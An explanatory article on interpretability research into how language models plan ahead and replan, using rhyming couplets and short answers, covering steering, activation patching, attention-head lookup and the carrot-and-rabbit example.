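# How language models replan when their text departs from an internal plan

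## What an internal plan is and how text can depart from it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot go back and revise. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token. Even so, some models internally represent a word several tokens before writing it. That word is the target, though in other cases the target is a rhyme sound or the answer to a question.

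Rhymed verse is the usual test case because the rhyme limits how a line can end long before the model writes the ending. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the opening line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the continuation "and hoped that dawn would end the night." If the model already represented "night" internally when it wrote "and hoped", it may have chosen the words in between to lead to "night".

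The text can also fail to match the target, because models choose tokens partly at random, other people can put words into a model's output, and researchers can alter the internal representation directly. It is not obvious what a model does then, and the three main views of how the target works make different predictions. The model may set the target early and build the text toward it, look the target up again when it needs it, or re-estimate it as the text accumulates. Telling these views apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces a token and what it can no longer change afterwards.

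### One step of generation

The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the most recent position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities, and a sampling routine draws one token, which is added to the text as input to the next step.

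Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a toy case. The text is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where z is the score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the three tokens get probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so about one run in ten continues with "car". Lowering T to 0.5 lifts "cat" to about 0.86, and raising it to 2 drops "cat" to about 0.50. As T approaches zero the top token wins every time, which is greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes chance out of the process, though the top-ranked token can still be a poor fit with a target further on.

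The network computes a probability for each possible next word, and a sampler outside the network picks one at random. The network first receives the chosen word as input at the next position. Its internal state at the position where "dawn" was one of the candidates is therefore the same whichever word the sampler picked.

### Why earlier states stay as they are

Standard language models use causal attention, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so later tokens cannot change a state the model has already computed. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls this property "causal prefix invariance" and derives it for every layer. Generation software relies on this property to avoid recomputing the whole text at each step. It stores the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions (the keys and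 values) and reuses them. Krishnamurthy describes this store, the KV cache, as the state of the process and the sampled token as the action taken on it. Together, they determine the next state.

Standard causal attention keeps the states of earlier tokens fixed, but this is a design choice. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a form of attention that updates the keys of earlier tokens with information from later ones.

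Suppose a model has formed the target "night" at the line break after "fright". Whatever it writes next, that representation stays unchanged in the cache, and later positions can attend to it. The model can therefore replan only at later positions, which can form a new target or give the old one less weight. The cache can then hold both an abandoned target and its replacement, which is one reason to think the old target might return.

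For the same reason, an old plan survives an edit only if the edit comes after the planning site. A planning site is a token position where changing the internal state changes the later target, and it is assumed here to be the line break. If someone changes "fright" to "fear" in the first line, the model has to recompute its state at the line break and everything after it. It forms a plan to fit the new line, and no trace of "night" remains. If someone instead changes "dawn" in the second line, the state at the line break stays the same, and only the states from the edited word onward change.

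### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a token or concept that causes it to write that token or concept later, with at least one other token in between. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context in which the target fits.

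Their simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "accountant", so the next word has to be "an". In Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, they found that a representation of "accountant" was already active at "is" and pushed the model toward "an" over "a". That meets both conditions. A sentence about the capital of Texas may meet only one. A model may represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, but the model would write the "is" in between even without representing the capital.

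Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use nearly the same pair of terms, but they count it as forward planning whenever an earlier position encodes properties of the goal. Only their definition of *successful* planning includes the causal requirement, and it also requires that the intermediate words make the goal more likely. Their targets in verse are rhyme families such as "-ight" rather than single words.

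Both groups require causal evidence because a future word is easy to find in a model's internal state, but its presence there is hard to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict many of its future tokens from its internal state, yet counting in twos takes no planning. In verse, the line break may attend to the rhyme word just before it and so pick up information about the rhyme that no later computation uses. Ma and Rui found what looks like this in most of the models they tested. The coming rhyme was readable at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but changing the state there substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

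*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an alternative to planning called pure improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme word only when it has to write it. A model that improvises well can produce good couplets, so the finished poem doesn't show whether the model planned it.

### Reading and changing the internal state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the coming rhyme word, from a model's internal state. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far better than control probes predicted the token eight places ahead in ordinary text. The control probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The signal is therefore real and specific to verse, although, for the reasons above, a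 probe shows only that information is present.

Features are directions in a model's internal state that represent recognisable concepts. To find them, researchers train an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs while using only a few active units at a time. Many of those units respond to one idea, such as a particular word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The imitation is rough. When they replaced a smaller test model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. An explanation based on features might therefore describe the transcoder better than the model, so they check their explanations by changing features in the original model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Hanna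 and Ameisen did the same with the "accountant" type of feature. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where it had been wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, which a model can get right by default because "a" is the more common article.

Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal state, or raising or lowering a feature, to change what the model writes. It does not require a transcoder. Maar and colleagues took the average state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. If the second line then ends with a rhyme for "pain", the change at that token influenced a word many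 tokens later.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, save part of its internal state, and substitute it for the corresponding part during a run on another prompt. Because the saved state came from real text, patching avoids the concern that steering with an amplified vector may push the model into a state no text would produce.

Patching one component at a time can show that it adds 0.5 to a score, but generally not whether it would still add 0.5 after an earlier component had changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate that, for idealised linear connections, such patches miss 30% of the dimensions of a broad class of possible mechanisms when two sites are involved, and 71% when five are. They tested directly whether a component's effect stays the same in one published circuit, in the small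 model GPT-2. The assumption held up well there, with the effect changing by a median of 2.6% of its usual size. In verse, however, Ma and Rui found that patching single attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) at the line break in Gemma-3-27B had no measurable effect, while patching five together moved the rhyme in 46% of samples.

### Three kinds of departure

A departure is any event that leaves the text and the internal plan mismatched. The most ordinary kind occurs when the sampler happens to pick an unlikely token. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) documents an extreme case, in which a language model produced a stray Tibetan token in the middle of a coherent passage. In the report's cases of this kind, the top-ranked token was a sensible continuation, most often "the", and the top three tokens held a median of about 70% of the probability. The rest was spread over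 a long tail of unlikely tokens, which the sampler occasionally picked. Such a pick changes the text but leaves the model's earlier internal states unchanged.

Some sampled tokens greatly affect the outcome of a text, and others hardly affect it at all. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and regenerated the rest of the text from each token and from its likely alternatives. They found "forking tokens", where choosing a different token changed the outcome. On one trivia question, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it switched to Mia Sara. By contrast, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began its solutions to school maths problems with an unlikely first token, it got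 about as many right as when it began with its most likely one. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at unexpected tokens might mean a model settles the outcome as it samples rather than in advance. That is possible, but neither experiment examined the model's internals. A changed answer could equally mean that the model had a plan and abandoned it, and an unchanged one could mean that it worked out the same answer separately each time.

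An outside edit has the same mechanical effect as sampling an unlikely token, because the text changes but the model's earlier internal states do not. The usual form is a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn and the model then continues. Standard attention doesn't mark who wrote a token, so if the prefilled words are the ones the model would have sampled, the computation is identical. Most edits, however, contain words the model would not have chosen, and models do register this. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked a chat model to think of a food, a sport or a philosopher, and found that it had largely settled on a topic before writing anything. When they began its answer with a different topic, such as haggis, its later predictions became less certain in all eight subject areas they tried. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*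 (2026) distinguishes silent drift, where the continuation returns to the model's natural answer without comment, from explicit correction, where the model disowns the earlier words. In other examples, the model continues in the direction of the inserted text.

An intervention on the internal state instead changes the plan and leaves the existing text as it is. For example, in a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", researchers at Anthropic suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break and injected one for "green".

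Most of the published evidence on replanning comes from interventions of this kind. They are convenient because a researcher who installs a target knows what it is, whereas after a stray token the researcher must first work out what the model's target was. But most of the verse experiments intervene at the end of the first line, before the model has written any of the second, so there is no partly written phrase to repair. The new target conflicts with the first line, which still ends in "grab it" or "fright", and later positions that attend to that ending can still pick up the old rhyme. Success in such an experiment shows that a model can pursue an installed target. It is weaker evidence about everyday departures, such as when a model is five words into a line and the sixth is wrong.

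### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the model was heading for "and hoped that dawn would end the night", and the sampler draws "someone" in place of "dawn". The line could then go in four directions:

- The model keeps the target and the route, carrying on with the words it would have used anyway: "and hoped that someone would end the night."
- It keeps the target and finds a new route: "and hoped that someone would stay the night."
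- It replaces the target: "and hoped that someone had brought a light."
- It loses the target, and the line ends without a rhyme: "and hoped that someone would be home soon."

Whether a departure replaces the target or reaches it by a new route depends on what the target was. Writing "light" replaces the target if the model represented the word "night", but reaches the old target by a new route if the model represented only the sound "-ight".

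Hanna and Ameisen saw several of these outcomes when they gave Qwen-3 models the wrong article or verb before the answer. After "a" in place of "an", or the reverse, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40% of the time, even though this was ungrammatical. In a second task, the models had to say how many animals were left after some had gone. When the answer was one but the verb was "are", the smaller models almost always gave the correct number, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models got the number right much less often after a wrong verb, and when the wrong verb was "is", they tended to write "1" regardless of the correct answer. The small models' persistence may not reflect a plan, since they could be working out the number only when they reach it.

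It is not obvious which of these behaviours counts as robust. Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* argues that a human intention should be stable, meaning that it rationally resists reconsideration, but should remain open to reconsideration when circumstances change enough. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes this as balancing the stability that complex goals need with the flexibility needed in a changing world. By that standard, a model that forced "night" onto the end of every line would do as badly as one that dropped it as soon as an odd word appeared.

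## The view that the target is set early and the line is built toward it

On this view, a model selects a line's ending, or at least its rhyme, before writing the line's first word, and the words in between follow from that choice. If so, changing the early representation of the ending should change both the ending and the words that lead up to it, and making the same change later in the line should have much less effect. Detecting the coming rhyme in the model's activations at the line break is not enough to establish this view.

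The experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) come closest to meeting those conditions. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### The carrot couplet

Researchers asked a language model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

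To test how the model chose "rabbit", the researchers computed an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that made it more or less likely. An important part of the path to "rabbit" ran through the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the subject matter combining only at the last word to make "rabbit" more likely.

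The path starts at "it", the last token of the first line. Features there activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit". Some features cover only part of the sound, such as those for words containing the "ab" of "grab". The word features at the line break then feed into features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit". So the model had at least two candidate endings at the line break, and "set early" may mean a shortlist more than a single decision.

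The researchers then computed a second graph, starting from the word "like" in the middle of the line. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features increased the activity of a group of features that are usually active just before phrases such as "like a", which made a comparison more likely. A comparison is a convenient way to connect a man's hunger to a rabbit. This is backward planning in the sense defined earlier, since the representation of the ending helps determine a word about four tokens before it.

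A graph of this kind describes only part of the transcoder's imitation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of the successes. The case for an early target therefore depends mostly on what happened when they changed features in the original model.

### Changing the target changes the line

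The researchers first kept the second line as the model had written it and changed only the features at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, or injected others, and measured the probability of the last word. These changes strongly affected that probability, even though the model had chosen the words just before it, "like a starving", to lead to "rabbit".

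Next they looked at the middle of the line. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model replaced the comparison, including the word "like", with a phrase that suits "habit". Maar and colleagues quote the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". "Habit" was the other candidate at the line break, so the model seems to have fallen back on an ending it already represented.

Finally, the researchers had the model regenerate the whole second line after each change, and the structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. They drew 500 samples per experiment, enough to estimate the share of lines with a given ending to within four or five percentage points.

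One of these changes used a feature for "green" that came from a different poem and responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. The researchers injected either this feature or the one for "rabbit" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

One of the poems opens with "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". The two injections produced these lines:

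- With "green": "Upon the meadow's verdant green."
- With "rabbit": "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

The line ending in "green" differs from the original from its first word. The line ending in "rabbit" keeps "Illuminating the" and changes only after that, which makes sense because those words can lead to "rabbit" about as well as to "night". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the injected target overrode the rhyme that the text called for. If the model had chosen its last word only on reaching it, by checking what rhymes with "light", it should not have written "green" or "rabbit".

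The rebuilt lines vary in quality. After "There once was a bot named Claude", the injections produced "who tried to be helpful and green" and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Another published success for "rabbit" ends with "like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

The most serious limit on this evidence, which Lindsey and colleagues report themselves, is that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have had no feature for the word in question, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often the model follows a target that researchers install, not how often it forms one of its own.

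### Where in the text the change has to come

To find out where the model represents the target, the researchers tried the same intervention at each token. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and checked whether the model predicted a different last word. The intervention worked only at the line break, which is also the only place where the planning features are normally active.

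This result rules out the simple explanation that the injected feature in the "green" experiments merely made the model more inclined to write "green". If that were so, the injection should have worked at least as well on the tokens just before the end of the line, but it had no effect there. The result is also evidence against the view that the model forms a new target at every token, since the most recent target should then matter most. This second argument is weaker, because a later version of the target could take a form that these features don't capture.

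An attribution graph takes the model's attention as given, so it can show that later positions use what is stored at the line break, but not how they come to attend to it. Maar and colleagues point out that the Haiku study also did not analyse the internal state at the last word of the first line, just before the line break. That word mattered a great deal in the open models they tested.

### Steering 23 open models

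The Haiku results come from a handful of examples in one closed model, and outsiders cannot repeat them. Even on an open model, training the transcoder takes days on expensive hardware. Maar and colleagues therefore used plain steering, which let them test 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models came from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. For nearly all of them, they tested both the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and the version trained further to follow instructions.

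They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight", "-ake" and "-oat", and had another language model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to compute the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. Each vector was the difference between two families' average states, multiplied by 1.5, as in the earlier example of "pain" and "sick". A multiplier of 1 often worked, but slightly larger values gave more consistent results. Averaging over many lines cancels most of what is specific to any one line, such as its subject, and subtracting removes what the two families share, so what remains should be mostly the difference in rhyme. The strongest models needed very few examples, sometimes a single pair of lines.

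They added this vector at one token at the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line without further steering. They sampled 50 continuations for each test line, or 1,000 couplets per condition. They then compared how often the unsteered model rhymed with the first line to how often the steered model rhymed with the family they were steering toward.

In most models the two rates were similar. A model that rhymed well with "brick" rhymed about as well with "pain" after steering, even though "brick" was still in the text. The steered rate fell well short only in the weakest rhymers, the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Larger models and instruction-trained models rhymed more reliably before steering. The steered rates are something of a best case, since the researchers picked the layer and position where steering worked best in each model.

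Steering also changed the middle of the line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on. In an example from Gemma-3-27B, steering changed the most likely word after an opening "Now" from "it" to "all". The overall probabilities with and without steering were still similar at that point but differed substantially by the next comma. A separate test, in which the model completes the second line without seeing the first, also suggests that the new words make the new rhyme more likely.

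These results support the view less directly than the Haiku experiments do, because all the models responded to a vector at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to one at the line break. A vector added at "brick" might change the model's record of how the first line ended, which the model could use whenever it needs a rhyme, rather than change a plan.

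There is better evidence that Gemma-2-9B represents an upcoming rhyme. Maar and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder, which is related to a transcoder but breaks down a model's internal state instead of imitating its computation. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also systematically active at the line break after the first line, where a rhyme was due, but not after the second, where none was. If the feature only recorded the sound of the line just finished, it should have been active at both. The researchers could also change the rhyme by adding a vector, built from this feature and its counterpart for "-eep", at the line break. After a first line ending in "weep", this produced the "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 continuations. The corresponding feature in Llama-3.1-8B was not active at line breaks, and the researchers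 could not steer that model there either.

### From "every trick" to "sun and rain"

Experiments on Gemma-2-9B also provided the missing explanation of how the target reaches later words. One of the test couplets begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it at the line break toward rhymes in "-ain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain".

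The two versions diverge after "enduring", where the next word is either "every" or "sun". Each word leads to a rhyme but is not the rhyme itself. Without steering, "every" scores 2.6 higher than "sun". At a temperature of 1, that makes it about 13 times as likely, because the ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores. With steering, "sun" scores 5.48 higher, which makes it about 240 times as likely as "every".

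The researchers then traced the difference to two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They ran the model without the steering vector but replaced these two heads' outputs at the current token with the outputs they produce under steering. This put "sun" ahead by 4.61. Full steering moved the gap from −2.6 to 5.48, a shift of 8.08, and the two heads alone moved it by 7.21, or 89% of that.

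They did the same for three other couplets. In the table, a positive number means the model assigns a higher probability to the first token of the new ending.

| Original ending → steered ending | Share recovered | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every trick" → "sun and rain" | 89% | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 |
| "in vain" → "quite sick" | 59% | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 |
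| "where true joy will sing" → "bathed in golden light" | 93% | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 |
| "day and the night" → "the ages they sing" | 66% | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 |

Two of the hundreds of heads in the model account for most of the steering effect in all four cases, but in the last case the model still prefers the original ending when only those heads are replaced. Four couplets are also a small sample, and the researchers chose points where steering had made a large difference.

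Throughout the second line, these heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They affect the next word only at certain points, usually toward the end of the line. Later layers then turn the information they bring into predictions of particular words. This fits the view that the target stays in one place while the model writes the line toward it. But a target that later positions must keep fetching is only partly "set early", and one would expect the same heads if the model looked up the rhyme when it needed it.

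### Answers to questions

Early targets would matter less if models set them only in verse, so Maar and colleagues looked for them in short answers to questions. The intermediate word was the article, "a" or "an". They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". They then computed steering vectors from questions that suggest one noun or the other and added them at or near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer.

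Steering made the target noun more common in the answers, and in all 23 models it also shifted the article toward the form that fits that noun. When the question was about an eye, for example, steering toward "heart" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often. As in the "accountant" example, the upcoming noun influenced the word before it.

Steering affected the noun less than it affected rhymes. When a question strongly suggested one answer, steering toward the other noun produced that noun much less often than a question about it would have. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so a vector at one of them captures only part of it. The heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B contributed little here, and a different head seemed to matter, so the model does not use one mechanism for all early targets.

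In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B, researchers tried to separate a planned answer from a planned verb. In one question, there were 7 keys, 4 were lost, and the model had to say how many were left. The answer began "Now there", and the model normally continued "are 3". When the researchers steered at the question mark toward the answer "1", the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58% for this question.

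The vector might have changed only the verb, with "1" following because "is" calls for a singular. The researchers tested this by adding "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". In the steered runs, then, the vector must have carried something about the answer as well as the grammar. The result is fragile, however. Steering changed the number in only 9% of the test questions whose correct answer was 3, and it never changed a correct "1" to "3".

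### Editing one planned word

In Claude 3.5 Haiku the target appeared to be a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues mostly steered toward a family of rhymes. They had less success when they tried to steer toward one word, choosing between "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and at most 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only as models get larger.

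Two Anthropic papers from 2026 tested planned words in later Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Adding to the internal state along that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later. They estimated this effect by averaging across a thousand sample texts, so a direction reflects a general readiness to write a word rather than a response to one prompt.

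They gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then measured the amounts of the "fight" and "light" directions in the internal state, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. After "Prepared to face the", the model now gave "morning" a higher probability than "coming", and the line ended in "morning light".

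Both endings rhyme with "night", so the exchange changed the planned word while keeping the rhyme. The weaker steering results in the Gemma models had left this in doubt. Because the researchers made the exchange at every token position, it shows that a represented ending influences the word before it, but not that the planned word was fixed at the line break. It is also a single example. The same kind of exchange redirected the answer in 70% of 50 factual questions put to Sonnet 4.5, but Gurnee and colleagues give no such rate for verse.

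On a larger set of poems, the Jacobian lens recovered planned rhymes substantially better than two older methods when applied at the line break. One of the older methods, trained to match the model's next-token predictions, recovered almost none. The model therefore represents the planned word in addition to its guess about the next token.

The other paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), revisits the carrot example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first describes an internal state in ordinary language, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the vector is close to the original state. It doesn't require the description to be true, and the descriptions do contain made-up details.

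They applied this to the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than Haiku. At the line break, the description misquoted the first line but returned again and again to a rabbit. The researchers then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and took the difference, Δ. At the line break only, they replaced the state h with

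h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and α sets the strength. With α at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the state itself, so this is no gentle nudge.

At that strength and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, although neither rhymes with "grab it". One rebuilt line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The model could keep the comparison because it suits a mouse as well as a rabbit, and only the adjective had to change. The edited description, like the original, contained two candidates, and the model used both.

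The researchers estimated that the steering succeeded about half the time. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, because some became partly incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state outright with the vector for the edited description changed nothing in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

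Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents the result without qualification as Opus 4.6 planning to end its rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more cautious, suggesting that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in translation into words and back. If it is spread over several tokens, the finding of a single planning site at the line break in Haiku would not carry over to the larger model. The replacement experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

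### What the view predicts after a departure

If the target is set early, the effect of a departure depends on whether it changes the target or the words. When someone changes the target at the line break, the model should write a different line that leads to a different ending. The experiments with "green", "mouse" and the rhyme families support this, with success rates ranging from about half to nearly the model's normal rate of rhyming.

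If only the words change, the model should keep its original target. In the earlier example, where the sampler draws "someone" instead of "dawn", the model should find another way to end the line with "night". It should prefer "night" to "light" if the target was a specific word and not just a sound.

None of the verse experiments above changed the words in this way, but one came close. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the target but kept "His hunger was like a starving" in place, the model chose a last word that fit the new target, even though the preceding words pointed to a different ending. If a target amplified by researchers can outweigh the preceding words, an ordinary target might too, though perhaps less strongly.

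The question about the keys is a more direct case. Gemma-3-27B never wrote "1" after a forced "is", as one would expect if it had kept an earlier "3" as its planned answer. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models tended to write "1" after a forced "is", whatever the correct answer. Either those models drop a planned answer easily, or they had not yet chosen one when they reached the verb.

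The prediction is more complicated if the model keeps a shortlist of possible endings. Suppose that Claude 3.5 Haiku has written "His hunger was" and the sampler draws "a" instead of "like". The line is now hard to end with "rabbit", but "habit" fits well and was already active at the line break. The model could finish with "powerful habit" without forming a new target. It would have prepared both endings before the line began, though the result would look like replanning.

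## The view that the target is looked up again when it is needed

While a model writes the second line of a couplet, the first line stays in the text, where attention can reach it from every later position. A model that needs a rhyme for "fright" can read "fright" again near the end of the second line, so it doesn't have to choose an ending in advance. If models work this way, most couplets involve no plan that a departure could disrupt. The model may write an odd word in the middle of the line, but it can still look up the cue (the word to be rhymed).

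Claude 3.5 Haiku forms "rabbit" features at the line break, so at least one model does more than look up the target when it is needed. The evidence for lookup comes from open models, most of which seem not to use the line break when they rhyme.

### The couplet circuit in Qwen3-14B

Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen3-32B to generate 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics, then had Qwen3 models of several sizes write the second lines. Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near-rhymes that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". Hanna and Ameisen computed an attribution graph for the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model, so the graphs describe only how the models rhyme when they succeed.

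Their main example begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The rhyme reaches "laid" as follows:

1. At "stayed", some features mark the end of a line of verse. Others represent the sound of the word, with separate features for the vowel and the final "d".
2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning for its ending.
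3. About halfway through, features switch on that usually appear two to four tokens before a line break. They mark the approaching end of the line.
4. These features cause attention heads to look back to "stayed", where the end-of-line features attract them. The heads copy the rhyme-sound features into the second line.
5. The copied features stay active until the model writes a word with the right sound, in this case "laid". End-of-line features then switch on again, and the model ends the line.

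On this view, the attention heads carry forward a sound, and the model selects a word to match it only near the end of the line. The grammar of the example fits this account. The line uses "laid" for shadows, where the standard verb is "lay", because "laid" normally takes an object. A model that had prepared the line for "laid" might have included an object, though human poets also bend grammar for a rhyme.

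The graphs can't show why the heads attend to "stayed", so Hanna and Ameisen tested this part of the account by changing the models' features directly. When they reversed the end-of-line features at the end of the first line, setting them to −5 times their normal values, every model above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets it had previously rhymed. The lines were still fluent. Reversing the near-end features in the second line reduced rhyming by about as much.

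Another test amplified the near-end features when the second line was only three tokens long. The models then rhymed more than two tokens early, and some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This is hard to explain if the ending was fixed before the line began. The models seem more likely to fetch a rhyme whenever their features indicate that the line is about to end.

The evidence for particular attention heads is weaker. The researchers picked the five heads that depended most on the near-end features and redirected their attention from the end of the first line to the start of the text. Rhyming fell well below its original level but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they reversed the features, so other heads probably contribute to the rhyming too.

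In a minority of couplets, Qwen3-14B also had a feature for the particular word it was about to write, such as one for "night" just before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the model uses such features to plan a short phrase but not a whole line. They amplified these features while models continued simple children's stories, and sometimes got phrases like "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained the word, with the preceding words adapted to it. Lookup and planning are therefore compatible, since a model could look up the rhyme late and then plan the last three words.

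### Lookup outside verse

Models also use attention to fetch stored information in other tasks. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a general mechanism called a "lookback", in which the model stores information at one token together with an address. A later token holds a pointer that matches the address, and attention uses the match to bring the information forward when it is needed. The couplet circuit works in roughly this way, with the end-of-line features as the address and the rhyme sound as the stored information.

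Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found something similar in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside, say, the star. The model identified the relevant panel at the word "star" in the question. A group of 16 attention heads then fetched that panel's location at the colon where the answer begins. When they stopped these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen heads.

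When several panels match, the model must track which letters it has already listed. Gandikota and colleagues point out that it cannot pass a running record from one answer to the next. Whatever a token computes at one layer reaches later tokens only at a higher layer, so a record updated after every answer would soon run out of layers (this model has 36). The model instead recalculates its progress from the letters it has written. This limit doesn't rule out setting a rhyme target once at the line break, because every later position can read that target directly, but it does make rereading the text an attractive way to stay up to date.

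Training may also favour lookup. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token of text that someone else wrote, so the words before a rhyme already lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, because the model never has to finish a line that it set up badly. They expect the pressure to be stronger in models trained on their own output.

### A readable rhyme that most models do not use

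The Qwen3 circuit was identified using transcoders in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui used simpler methods on 14 models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-70B. They first tested whether a probe could predict the rhyme word better from the line break than from the first token of the second line, as it should if the model gathers information about the ending at the line break.

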